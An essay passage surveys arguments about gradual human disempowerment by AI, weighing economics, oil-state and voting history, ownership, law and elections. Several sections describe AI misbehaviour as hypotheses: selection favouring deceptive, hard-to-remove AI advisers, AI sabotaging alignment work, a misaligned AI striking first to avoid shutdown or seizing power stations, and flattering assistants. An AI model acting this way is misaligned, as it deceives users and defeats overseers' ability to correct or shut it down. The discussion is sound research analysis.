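Suppose that in an hour an AI system can complete 100 tax returns or advise 10 patients, while a person can complete 2 returns or advise 1 patient. In the time each takes to advise one patient, the AI could complete 10 returns and the person only 2. If computing power is scarce, it makes sense to have the AI do taxes and leave the patients to the person.

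This guarantees people some work, but it doesn't guarantee a good wage. Restrepo's limit on wages still applies, so if the AI costs $1 an hour to run and can advise each patient for 10 cents, a person who advises one patient an hour can earn at most 10 cents an hour. Drago and Laine cite the economic writer Matthew Barnett, who describes ways AI could push wages below what people need to live. A huge supply of AI workers could make each additional worker, human or AI, less valuable. Owners of land and other things in fixed supply could take most of the gains. And people need to earn enough to buy food, a minimum cost that AI doesn't have.

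The theory of comparative advantage also doesn't predict who will be in charge. People might end up specializing in conversation or care while AI systems decide which hospitals to build.

### Competition and natural selection

AI can gain a larger share of leadership positions even if no organization replaces a human leader with an AI, because organizations led by AI may fail less often. Suppose AI manages 10 of 100 companies and people manage the other 90. Each year, 10 percent of the human-managed companies fail, compared with 4 percent of the AI-managed ones. New companies replace those that fail, and their founders choose human or AI management in proportion to the number of surviving companies of each type. AI would manage half of the companies after about 34 years.

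The result depends on how much better the AI-managed companies do. If 9 percent of them failed each year instead of 4 percent, AI would need almost 200 years to reach half. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate the size of this difference. A commenter on the LessWrong forum asked for more concrete scenarios and empirical claims in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and an estimate of this difference would be a good place to start.

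The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applied the same reasoning to AI systems themselves in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Evolution by natural selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in success. AI systems differ from one another, developers build new ones from the designs and data of old ones, and customers keep some and abandon others. Hendrycks argues that this process will tend to favor selfish AI systems, meaning those good at spreading and gaining resources and influence, including through deception.

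This adds a reason to expect the third and fourth steps to go badly. Kulveit and colleagues explain why organizations would replace people, and Hendrycks explains which AI systems would take their place. An AI adviser that makes itself hard to remove will on average stay longer than one that recommends a cheaper rival. After many rounds of replacement, most advisers could be hard to remove, even if no developer wanted this.

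One objection is that people choose which AI systems survive, much as breeders chose which dogs to keep, which made dogs friendlier to people. But breeders can select only for traits they notice. Biting is easy to notice in a dog, while an AI that deceives its users well looks honest. The strength of the objection therefore depends on whether developers learn to detect deception.

### Coordination to keep people in charge

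People could also agree to limit competition. Suppose two countries decide every year whether to keep human commanders in charge of their armies. If both keep them, each gets 3 points. If both hand command to AI, each gets 1, because accidental war becomes more likely. If just one hands over command, it gets 5 points and the other gets nothing.

In any single year, each country does better by handing over command, whatever the other does. But if each can see what the other has done and will respond to a handover by permanently handing over command itself, the country that goes first gets 2 more points that year but 2 fewer in every later year. It therefore does worse overall if the rivalry is likely to last. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to Kulveit and colleagues, expects countries to cooperate in this way because only a few countries and companies lead in AI,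 governments can regulate the companies, and AI could help leaders negotiate.

The cooperation breaks down if a one-year lead would let one country win permanently. It also breaks down if neither country can tell who really commands the other's army, which is likely because figureheads are hard to recognize from outside.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, another LessWrong discussion, one of Kulveit's co-authors doubts that better advisers would solve this. If several small states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might end the race, but they might also compete to be the first to make a threat they can't withdraw, or the weaker states might refuse a complicated deal for fear of losing power under it later. The co-author is uncertain and says the disagreement depends on whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter at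 the same time, but nobody has good evidence on that question yet.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue that institutions serve people because they need them. In their account, powerful actors such as states and large companies care about ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten the powerful, through votes or revolt. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to build schools and roads and to run fair courts, because these make the citizens more productive.

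If AI did the work instead, this reason would disappear. Drago and Laine call the result the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. In reply to a common objection, they argue that most parents will probably still want a human teacher, but this won't save teachers' jobs if the state no longer gains anything by paying for schools.

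Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil in this respect. An oil state still needs some people to run the wells, the offices and the army, but AI and robots could eventually do all of this work. Oil also runs out, which gives a ruler some reason to educate the population for when it is gone.

They also suggest watching the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes. In 2022, that share averaged 11.5 percent in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75 percent. If other governments came to rely on taxes from AI companies in a similar way, they would depend much less on their citizens' work. But Norway is a prosperous democracy, so a high share doesn't necessarily mean that a government has stopped serving its people.

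### Evidence from oil states

Two oil states show how much the outcome can vary. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Throughout that period, each was ruled by an autocrat who had come to power in the 1970s, when both countries were desperately poor.

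Oman quickly expanded public services, and child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the president's small circle kept the money, and infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog assume that rulers want above all to stay in power, and that they share the money when they think this will protect them from threats.

That explanation supports part of the argument. If Oman's ruler was generous because he feared a revolt, AI police and soldiers who made revolts hopeless would remove that reason. But the comparison also shows that getting income from something other than citizens' work doesn't determine how a government will treat its citizens.

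Researchers disagree about whether oil harms democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that rulers with oil money can keep taxes low, buy support and pay for stronger security forces, and that their economies may not produce the educated workers who have demanded a say in government elsewhere.

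Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that such comparisons can make old differences look like effects of oil. If a country was a monarchy for centuries before anyone found oil there, someone comparing it with Denmark may wrongly blame oil for the difference. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases starting before the country produced any oil. They found no general tendency for countries to become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources, and some of their results suggested the opposite.

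In 2014 Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that Haber and Menaldo's own data showed oil harming democracy from about 1980 onward. Foreign companies took most of the oil profits until the 1970s, when many governments took over their countries' oil industries. If Ross and Andersen are right, oil harms democracy mainly when the government controls the money.

In most countries, the profits from AI would at first go to private companies. A government that depended on taxing a few such companies, rather than owning them, might listen to them more than to voters, but it wouldn't control the money by itself.

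There is stronger evidence that oil helps autocrats stay in power than that it turns established democracies into autocracies. The leading AI companies are mostly in the United States, which has had elections for more than two centuries, so the Gulf monarchies may be a poor guide to its future. Oil states also sell their oil to countries where people still earn wages. If AI replaced workers everywhere, there would be no countries like that left to sell to. The analogy may therefore overstate the danger to old democracies and leave out problems that would arise only if AI spread worldwide.

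### Evidence from the history of voting

If states serve the people they need, we would expect them to have given more people the vote as they came to need more of them. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their populations for taxes and soldiers. They also point to South Korea and Taiwan, which became democracies about two generations after their autocratic governments invested in education.

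Some reforms fit this pattern. In 1918, after millions of men had fought in the First World War and large numbers of women had worked in wartime factories, Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and to many women over 30. In Belgium, a general strike in 1893 pushed parliament to let all adult men vote, although richer and better-educated men received extra votes. The strike worked because the economy needed the strikers, and a strike would have much less force if employers could use AI instead.

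Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offered a related explanation in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). They argued that the rich gave the poor the vote because of the threat of revolution. During unrest, the rich could promise to share their wealth, but the poor had no reason to believe they would keep the promise once things calmed down. The right to vote was more convincing because it was harder to take back.

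Other cases fit the dependence claim less well. Prussia drafted men from 1814 but gave the rich far more weight in elections to its parliament until 1918. For centuries, women did essential work and paid taxes but could vote almost nowhere, and New Zealand gave them the vote in 1893, when no war required their help. Dependence seems to give people bargaining power, but it doesn't always win them rights, and they sometimes win rights for other reasons.

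A government's dependence on its people can also lead it to control them rather than serve them. Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan to support the link between states' needs and public schooling. But Paglayan's *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022) traces many public school systems to rulers who wanted obedient citizens after violent internal conflict. A state that no longer needed its people's cooperation might control them less in some ways, even if it also did less for them.

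The biggest gap in the historical evidence is that it mainly shows how people gained rights, while the argument is about people losing rights they already have. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, and nobody lost the vote as a result. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because the government still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers. No democracy has yet stopped needing most of its citizens altogether.

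### Would aligned AI prevent the drift?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people might lose nothing by letting AI systems make decisions, if those systems did what people wanted. It also argues that refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. Similarly, a patient who lets a skilled surgeon operate gives up control but is more likely to get the result she wants.

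According to the essay, most people could lose influence once nobody needs their work, but probably not everyone could. The few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and strong reasons to listen. The essay's rough guess is that all of humanity losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or a few people gaining extreme power.

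Kulveit and colleagues reply that the problem can arise even if every AI system follows its instructions. An insurer's AI raises profits, a lobbying firm's AI gets regulations loosened, and a news site's AI attracts more readers. Each does what its owner asked, but nobody asked any of them to protect the public's influence over insurance. The disagreement is partly about what "aligned" means, because an AI that serves the institution running it may do very little for the people that institution is supposed to serve.

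*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether AI would stay slightly misaligned long enough for humans to lose influence gradually. During that time, millions of AI systems could work on alignment at more than 100 times human speed. Reasonably trustworthy systems should make progress and fix the misalignment. If they secretly sabotaged the work instead, the danger would be power-seeking AI, a different and more familiar threat.

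The essay then describes a version of the drift that its author finds more convincing. In this version, about 20 leading AI companies compete, along with hundreds of firms that adapt their models for particular customers. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks, so companies that sell more truthful AI lose business. Everyone still has access to the truth, but fewer and fewer people want it as they adopt views that justify what they are doing, such as not caring what happens in 20 years.

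According to *Luke Drago*, a profile by the research training program MATS, Drago co-founded Workshop Labs to counter disempowerment by building AI models aligned with individual users. The company has since joined Thinking Machines, an AI company. This shows interest in the idea, but it doesn't show that such models can compete with ones that serve institutions.

### Will people fight back?

According to this argument, each loss of influence leads to others. Companies with AI profits can lobby for looser rules that increase those profits. The government could instead tax the profits and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because solving an economic problem through the state requires the state to keep acting in people's interests.

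The total loss of influence depends on how strongly a loss in one domain causes losses in others. If each point of influence that people lose leads to the loss of another half a point elsewhere, the total levels off at two points (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on). If each point leads to the loss of more than one further point, the losses keep growing until something stops them. Kulveit and colleagues describe how the losses would spread but do not estimate how much further loss each point would cause. The same links between domains could also help people, since voters who still control the state can use it to protect their incomes.

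In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that this second possibility deserves much more attention. Jedlička objects that the scenario contains only feedback that makes things worse, and that its society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real people organize, form coalitions and fight over new technology. They also react to what they expect. Customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who believe AI is about to take their power might likewise cause a crisis before that happens. Jedlička calls such a crisis a social singularity.

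This is a good criticism of any forecast that projects a smooth decline, but it doesn't show that the opposition would win. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to make resistance harder, and competition to displace those who hold back from using AI. A violent conflict over AI might also speed up the loss of human influence if each side gave its AI systems more authority to try to win.

English history offers some support for both sides. The king is now a figurehead, so an office can outlast its power. But kings lost their power partly through sudden upheavals. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688. If AI took over from human rulers in a similar way, people would probably notice.

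### Is the loss permanent?

A society can hand over many decisions and later take them back. Disempowerment would be permanent, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines it, only if people also lost the means to take those decisions back, such as the right to decide, other systems to switch to, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Anyone who claims the loss is permanent has to explain how people would lose each of these.

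*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) tries to explain how this could happen in governments. It starts with AI systems that give resources to whichever problem attracts the most attention. Human debate looks slow and expensive next to these systems, so governments cut it back and delegate more to AI. Officials lose the skills they no longer use, and eventually nobody can challenge the AI's decisions. The insurer's head of claims in the earlier example is already in this position.

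But companies can sometimes recover lost skills. The insurer could hire analysts from another company or train new ones in months or a few years. This would be much harder if every insurer had let its analysts go and universities had stopped teaching the subject. The paper relies on reasoning rather than data, and each step could be weak in practice.

A slow process also gives people time to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that society will understand the problem better once it starts, and will be able to use powerful AI against it. That makes sense if people can see their influence shrinking. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people may not notice, or may notice only after they have weakened the votes, protests and public debate they would need to respond.

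### Attempts to measure disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that researchers track several economic measures, including AI's share of GDP (counted separately from the shares of labor and capital), the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI spends without supervision. In politics, they suggest measuring the complexity of laws as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them. Longer laws aren't always harder to understand, though, and laws were growing longer well before AI.

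The largest study so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looks at individuals. It used software that protects users' privacy to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could give users false beliefs, replace their own value judgments, or lead them to act against their values. Two of the four researchers also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, and two work at Anthropic.

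The most common kind of severe case, in which a conversation could badly distort a user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In some conversations, users asked dozens of times for the exact wording of romantic messages and seemed to send them nearly unchanged. A few later regretted it, and one wrote that "it wasn't me".

Moderate or severe cases became more common in conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell why. AI may have changed, users may have come to trust it more, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Users also rated conversations with such cases more positively than average. This fits the worry that customers will choose AI that weakens their judgment, although the ratings measure only what people liked at the time.

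The study defines disempowerment differently from a loss of power over institutions. Losing a skill doesn't count if people can still understand the world and act on their values, so a sailor who uses GPS instead of the stars isn't disempowered. By the same definition, a minister with accurate beliefs and values of her own could count as empowered while an AI made all her decisions. Sharma and colleagues connect the two kinds of loss through competition. If teams of people and AI outperform people working alone, but their work reflects the people's values less, important work could drift away from human values before AI replaces anyone.

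Other researchers are still working on definitions. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines a person's power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and proposes AI systems that try to increase it and spread it fairly. By this definition, someone with money, free time and many options could be powerful without any say in government, so the measure might miss relative disempowerment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says researchers still need a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, even for armies alone. It suggests tracking military AI to detect a loss of control before the worst effects occur, since commanders may not notice each small decrease in their authority.

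## Whether ownership, law and votes can preserve human influence

People already influence and benefit from work they don't do. Shareholders choose the directors of companies they have never visited, and retired people live on what others produce. If AI does most of the work, people might keep their influence by owning the assets, reserving positions for humans in law, voting, or preferring human leaders, judges and artists. These could protect different things. Ownership might make people rich without giving them a say in how the assets are used, and a law might keep humans in those positions while AI makes the decisions.

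### Retiring among robots

In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree wants people she likes, low prices and protection from theft, but she doesn't need neighbors who share her values or have a use for her skills. Hanson argues that if the robots respect property, people could use their savings to buy a comfortable place in a very rich world, though not necessarily a central one.

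A comfortable retirement is less than influence. For ownership to give people influence as well, four premises have to hold:

1. People own most of the valuable assets when AI takes over the work.
2. Their assets stay valuable as the economy changes.
3. Governments and AI systems continue to respect ownership.
4. Owners can still direct whoever manages the assets for them.

In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson suggests why robots that could easily take people's property might not do so. If a society depends on contracts, breaking one established kind of contract risks weakening all the others. He therefore wants courts to enforce retirement and inheritance contracts strictly and for everyone, until the practice is so entrenched that later generations would not risk breaking it.

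A society can seize one group's property and still honor its contracts with everyone else. In the 19th century, the United States repeatedly broke treaties with Indigenous nations and took their land, while its courts went on enforcing contracts among settlers. Hanson proposes making the distinction between people and robots matter less and having both use the same institutions. That would help if human and AI property were so mixed together in the same funds and under the same courts that nobody could seize one without damaging the other.

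People can also lose their savings without anyone breaking a contract. A commenter on Hanson's post says that hyperinflation could wipe out all inherited wealth. If prices rose a hundredfold, a pension of $50,000 a year would buy what $500 buys now.

### Who would own an automated economy

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that once machines can do all the work, nearly all income will go to the owners of capital. Until now, owners have needed workers. Someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when the rich buy more hammers, each hammer earns less and each pair of hands earns more. This limit disappears once robots can use the hammers.

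The rich tend to save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel conclude that, without heavy taxes on capital, almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when full automation arrived, or to their heirs. Humans would still be the owners, but most people would own very little.

Many people have little wealth to start with. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 percent held no stock in 2022. Real estate makes up about half of the wealth held by the poorer half of the population, and Trammell and Patel doubt that an ordinary house in Kansas City would become much more valuable in an economy of robot factories. The first two premises could therefore be true of humanity as a whole but not of most people.

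The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, challenges the claims that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that only a global tax on capital could then prevent extreme inequality. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that economic debates about AI often leave important assumptions unstated. One such assumption in this debate is that states and AI systems will still honour people's ownership of shares when those people have no other power.

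Trammell and Patel also expect wealthy families to make more use of trusts, which can pass on a fortune without letting the heirs spend it quickly. A trust protects the fortune partly by giving control of it to a trustee, who decides what to buy and sell while the heirs receive money. If an AI did the trustee's work, a family could stay rich for centuries while the AI effectively held the position of influence.

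### Owners who kept control and owners who lost it

Shareholders can direct a company mainly by voting for the board, asking for information and raising concerns with managers, according to *Trump is driving capital out of capitalism* (Behar, 2026). Behar, who leads a group that campaigns through shareholder votes, argues that the American government is weakening these rights. Even if he exaggerates, his complaint shows that owners have only as much control as the law gives them.

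Scattered owners often don't use the control they have. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means classified 44 percent of the 200 largest American companies outside finance as controlled by their managers, because no owner had enough shares to direct the company. Someone with $1,000 in a company's shares gains $100 if a better board raises the company's value by 10 percent, which is a poor reward for studying the accounts and persuading thousands of other owners.

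Shareholders can overrule a company's managers when a few large funds vote on behalf of many shareholders. In 2021 Engine No. 1, an investment firm with about 0.02 percent of the oil company ExxonMobil's shares, got three of its candidates onto the board against the managers' wishes, with the support of large funds. Shareholders could overrule an AI manager in the same way if the funds still had people, or other AI systems, capable of judging its performance.

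A dispute over Airgas, an American gas supplier, shows how hard that judgment can be. In 2010 a rival, Air Products, wanted to buy the company, and Airgas's board blocked the deal with a "poison pill", a rule that makes a takeover extremely expensive. Shareholders elected three of Air Products' candidates to the board, but after seeing the company's own figures, the three agreed with the existing directors that the offer was too low. A Delaware court upheld the pill in 2011, and about five years later another buyer paid roughly twice as much per share.

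The Airgas directors looked like managers protecting their jobs, but they turned out to be right about the price. An AI manager that resists its owners could also be either entrenching itself or making them money, and the owners might not find out which for years. They would also depend on the AI for the figures they needed to judge it.

Governments can take property from owners directly. After the Second World War, Japan's government, under American occupation, forced landlords to sell more than a third of the country's farmland, which it resold to tenants. It paid fixed prices that inflation soon made almost worthless, so the landlords lost most of their wealth despite having legal titles and receiving compensation.

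Owners can also keep their property and lose their importance. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares people in an AI economy to the aristocrats who owned most of Europe's land before the Industrial Revolution. According to the essay, they had both the money to build factories and control of the government, yet within 200 years industrialists had overtaken them. It gives three reasons:

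- **New kinds of capital.** Factories and railways earned more than farmland and could grow much faster. Computing power and AI systems may do the same to today's assets.
- **No way to own a bit of everything.** Most growth came from new companies. Even now, someone who buys an index fund owns today's big companies and misses most start-ups.
- **Leaks.** Owners rarely capture all the value that others create with their capital.

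Even if people own all the computing power, AI systems that rent it can keep a large share of its value. Suppose five AI systems would pay at most $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2 for an hour of computing. If the owners have to set one price, they earn the most at $6, when three systems rent an hour each and pay $18 in total. Those three hours are worth $24 to the systems, so they keep a quarter of the value. The owners could collect all of it only if they knew what each hour was worth to each user, which is hard to know in a fast-changing economy.

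One reader draws the opposite lesson from the aristocrats, arguing that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another responds that this average counts only the families that survived as nobles. Settling this would require data on what happened to the typical noble family, including those that lost everything. A more important objection to the comparison is that the aristocrats' managers and workers had aims of their own. One reader argues that if AI systems reliably served their owners, those owners would be like aristocrats who held half of the capital and also had half of the industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them.

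Wealth that human owners lose can pass to AI only if AI can own property. Under present law, whatever an AI system earns belongs to its owner, so the money would move from some people to others. Whether ownership preserves human influence therefore depends heavily on whether the law lets AI hold property.

### Laws that reserve positions for people

Laws already reserve many positions for people, including seats on the boards of Delaware companies. Whether these laws last depends partly on how easily organizations can escape them. In 2024, a few months after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package, Tesla moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas without having to move its factories or customers. If one American state let AI systems serve as directors, and companies with AI directors earned more, other states would face pressure to follow. Laws about public office are safer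 from this kind of competition because a public body, such as a finance ministry, can't move to another jurisdiction.

Countries also compete for investment. Trammell and Patel describe an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. She leaves her old investments alone and puts all new ones in the other country. If capital earns 5 percent a year, the low-tax country has twice as much of her capital as the high-tax one after about a decade. If capital earns 100 percent a year, as it might with full automation, this takes at most a year. A country that required human managers could lose investment just as fast if the requirement reduced profits.

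Large economies can pressure smaller ones to change their rules. In 2010 the United States passed a law that threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from America if they hid American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. But Trammell and Patel warn that in an automated economy the country that attracts the most capital might outgrow the rest of the world combined, and punishing it would then hurt other countries too much for them to try.

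The laws most likely to survive competition between jurisdictions may also preserve the least human influence. Suppose a law requires a company with sales of $10 billion a year to employ ten human directors at $300,000 each. If the directors sign whatever an AI proposes, the law costs the company $3 million a year, or 0.03 percent of sales, and the company has little reason to move to another jurisdiction. If the law also makes them examine every major decision, and the delays cost 3 percent of sales, the company loses another $300 million a year and has a strong reason to move.

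Governments can limit this pressure by agreeing on common rules. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement does not provide for inspections, and both countries have an obvious reason to fear an accidental nuclear war. They would probably find it harder to agree on whether people or AI should run their factories.

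A law can also protect people's ability to make decisions rather than their titles. For example, it could require a ministry to employ enough analysts to prepare a serious alternative to each of an AI's major proposals. But the analysts would look like a waste of money in every year when the ministry accepted the AI's advice, and a government short of cash would be tempted to cut them.

### Rulers whose deputies took over

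Several monarchs kept their titles long after their deputies had started making the decisions. The Merovingian dynasty ruled the Franks in what is now France and western Germany. After King Dagobert I died in 639, power gradually passed to the mayors of the palace, who managed the royal household and later commanded the army. One mayor, Charles Martel, ruled for several years without a king. In 751 his son Pepin deposed the last Merovingian, Childeric III, and took the crown with the pope's approval.

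The courtier Einhard wrote that the last Merovingian kings sat on the throne with long hair and a beard and gave ambassadors the answers the mayor of the palace had told them to give. He said they had one small estate and traveled in an ox cart. Einhard worked for Pepin's son Charlemagne and, as World History Commons notes, felt eternally in his debt, so he had a motive to make the old dynasty look useless. Still, the mayors had led armies and chosen kings for generations before one of them, Pepin, became king.

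Japan's emperors kept their title for much longer after losing power. Shoguns, military rulers whom the emperors formally appointed, governed the country for most of the period between the late 12th century and 1868. For more than a century, even the shogun was a figurehead, because regents from the Hojo family made his decisions.

Some emperors tried to regain power. Go-Toba raised an army in 1221, lost, and spent the rest of his life in exile. Go-Daigo's allies overthrew the shogunate in 1333, but one of his own generals drove him out about three years later. In 1868, opponents of the last shogun restored imperial rule in the name of Emperor Meiji, who was 15, but they made most of the decisions themselves.

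Laws that reserve offices for people could keep AI's formal share of positions close to zero for a century while its effective share rose. A law that only a Merovingian could be king would have changed little in the year 700, because the mayors of the palace didn't need the title. But the emperor's title did help the rebels of 1868 justify removing the shogun. If people keep the legal right to dismiss AI systems, a later generation might use that right, provided it also has the strength to enforce it.

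The comparison is limited because mayors and shoguns had land, soldiers and families of their own, which an AI system lacks unless somebody gives it control of similar resources. These transfers of power were also all between people, so they don't show whether an AI system would try to take power.

### What makes governments obey elections

Elections preserve human influence only if the people with weapons respect them. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. They entered the building but didn't drag the lawmakers out, although a commander later testified that Yoon had ordered them to. The 190 lawmakers present voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. If the soldiers had been machines that followed every order, they would probably have cleared the chamber.

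Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive without human workers, but would not do so automatically. As long as it does survive, they expect voters to find redistribution easier than it is today. A government would no longer have to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

Trammell and Patel also dispute the idea that ordinary people have power only because the economy needs them. People can have power because they can destroy things, and AI may spread that ability widely, for example by making biological weapons easier to build. The two hope that societies can find a much milder way to give everyone real power. They compare this to exercise, which people used to get through physical work and now get at the gym.

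A commenter on the essay who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* rejects this argument. Biological weapons kill people, so they threaten a government less as it relies more on machines. If citizens could do so much damage, a government would also have a reason to watch them more closely or to want fewer of them. And the threat of destruction is a poor substitute for soldiers who refuse to fire, because it gives the most power to the most reckless person rather than to a majority.

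If AI replaces soldiers and officials, something else has to stop a leader who ignores an election. One possibility is AI systems built to refuse illegal orders. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (Yang and Zhai, 2025) distinguishes what an agent can decide from what it has the authority to decide. An AI soldier might recognize an illegal order and still have no authority to refuse it. Yang and Zhai expect most agents to remain assets whose owners control their power supply, maintenance and shutdown, and an AI soldier's owner would be the government whose orders it might need to refuse.

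Giving AI soldiers that authority creates a different problem, because they would help decide whether an election was valid. In a human army, thousands of people who think differently share the power to refuse. If 10,000 AI soldiers run on one model, they will probably all refuse or all obey.

A country could also divide control of its AI systems. For example, the army's systems might accept an order to act inside the country only if at least two of the president, parliament and the supreme court approve it. A president who lost an election could then not use these systems to stay in power without another institution's approval. But whoever installs the software updates could remove the rule, so the three institutions would also need to share control of the updates, and each would need experts who could check them.

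Ownership and law both depend on people carrying out court orders, such as an order to return someone's shares. Suppose a forecaster gives ownership, law and elections each a 70 percent chance of preserving human influence. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97.3 percent (1 − 0.3³). If they all succeed or fail together because each depends on the police and army obeying the law, the chance is 70 percent.

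### A preference for people

People may want humans to do certain things however good AI becomes, but wanting humans to do work is different from wanting them to hold power. Nurses and violinists can earn a good living because people want a human in those jobs, but the jobs aren't influential positions. Computers have beaten the world's best chess players since 1997. Millions of people still watch human tournaments, but players consult computers when they want to know the best move.

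The preference for humans matters most for influential positions that people fill directly. Voters choose lawmakers but not the governor of the central bank. Shareholders elect a company's directors, but if they believe an AI chief executive would raise the value of a $100 billion company by 5 percent, they would expect insisting on a human to cost them $5 billion. A voter loses almost nothing by insisting on a human candidate, because a single vote rarely changes the result of a national election.

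If voters refused to elect AI, people would keep at least 82 percent of the posts on the list that Gerring and colleagues compiled, because so many of those posts are held by lawmakers.

The share would be much smaller on a list that included business and gave more weight to powerful posts. Suppose that, of 1,000 influential positions, the public insists on humans in 400, all in elected politics and the courts, and AI gets the other 600. People then formally hold 40 percent. If half of those 400 people sign whatever an AI proposes, people effectively hold 20 percent. If each of the other 600 posts also has twice as much influence as each of the 400, the human share falls to 12.5 percent (200/1,600). The numbers are invented, but AI could clearly make most of the decisions even if the public strongly preferred people.

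Preferences can change as well. The comment on Trammell and Patel's essay objects that economists tend to treat people's preferences as fixed, although culture shapes them. Yang and Zhai expect that AI tutors could influence the values of the children they teach, and a generation that grew up with such tutors might not find an AI judge strange.

Some reasons for preferring a person don't depend on habit. A defendant may want a judge who knows what prison would mean for a human being, or one whom other people can remove and punish. Better AI wouldn't remove these reasons, though it might make them harder to act on. If AI judges convicted far fewer innocent people, defendants would have to decide whether having a human judge was worth the greater risk of a wrongful conviction.

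### Property rights for AI

These four supports are all meant to keep power with people, but Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving some of it to AI in exchange for safety. They focus on future AI systems that are as capable as people, make long-term plans and have goals people didn't want them to have.

Under today's law, an AI system with unwanted goals would be a company's property, and the company would want to switch it off or retrain it once it noticed those goals. The AI could expect this and might strike first. People could expect that too, which would give them a reason to act even sooner. Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help much, because it already expects to be switched off.

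Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be switched off wouldn't solve the problem either. The AI would gain only what people gave up, and it couldn't trust them to keep honoring the right as it became more capable. They instead propose giving AIs three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, to own property and to sue for damage. For example, an AI could trade a cancer treatment for computing time. Both sides would gain from each trade, and they would lose all future trade if they went to war.

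The payoffs below are invented, but they illustrate the argument. Each number is what one side gets:

| This side's choice | If the other side is peaceful | If the other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Peace without trade | 3 | 0 |
| Peace with trade | 8 | 0 |
| Attack | 4 | 1 |

Without trade, each side does one point better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had stayed peaceful. With trade, peace is better if the other side is also peaceful, but attacking is still better if the other side attacks, so the two sides still need some trust. Peace is better whenever the chance that the other side will be peaceful is above 20 percent. If trade added only 1.5 points instead of 5, that chance would have to be above 67 percent.

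Peace therefore depends on people having something valuable to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect AI to eventually outperform people at every task, but think comparative advantage could keep trade going if AI runs short of something people don't need, such as advanced chips. If AI runs short of energy instead, people become competitors, because they need energy to live. The AI would then gain more by seizing the power stations and letting people starve than by trading with them.

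Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems three rights that people have: to improve themselves, to copy themselves freely and to keep their activities private. Each could let AI become much stronger without people noticing in time. Their argument doesn't settle whether AI should vote. Foreign companies and immigrants often have enforceable contracts without a vote, and governments rarely tax them so heavily that trade becomes pointless.

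Giving AI systems the vote would directly threaten the influence people have through voting. A commenter on Hanson's post imagines 100 trillion AI systems voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it rusts metal, while 10 billion people want to keep it. People would have about 0.01 percent of the votes.

### Whether AI rights would speed up the transfer of power

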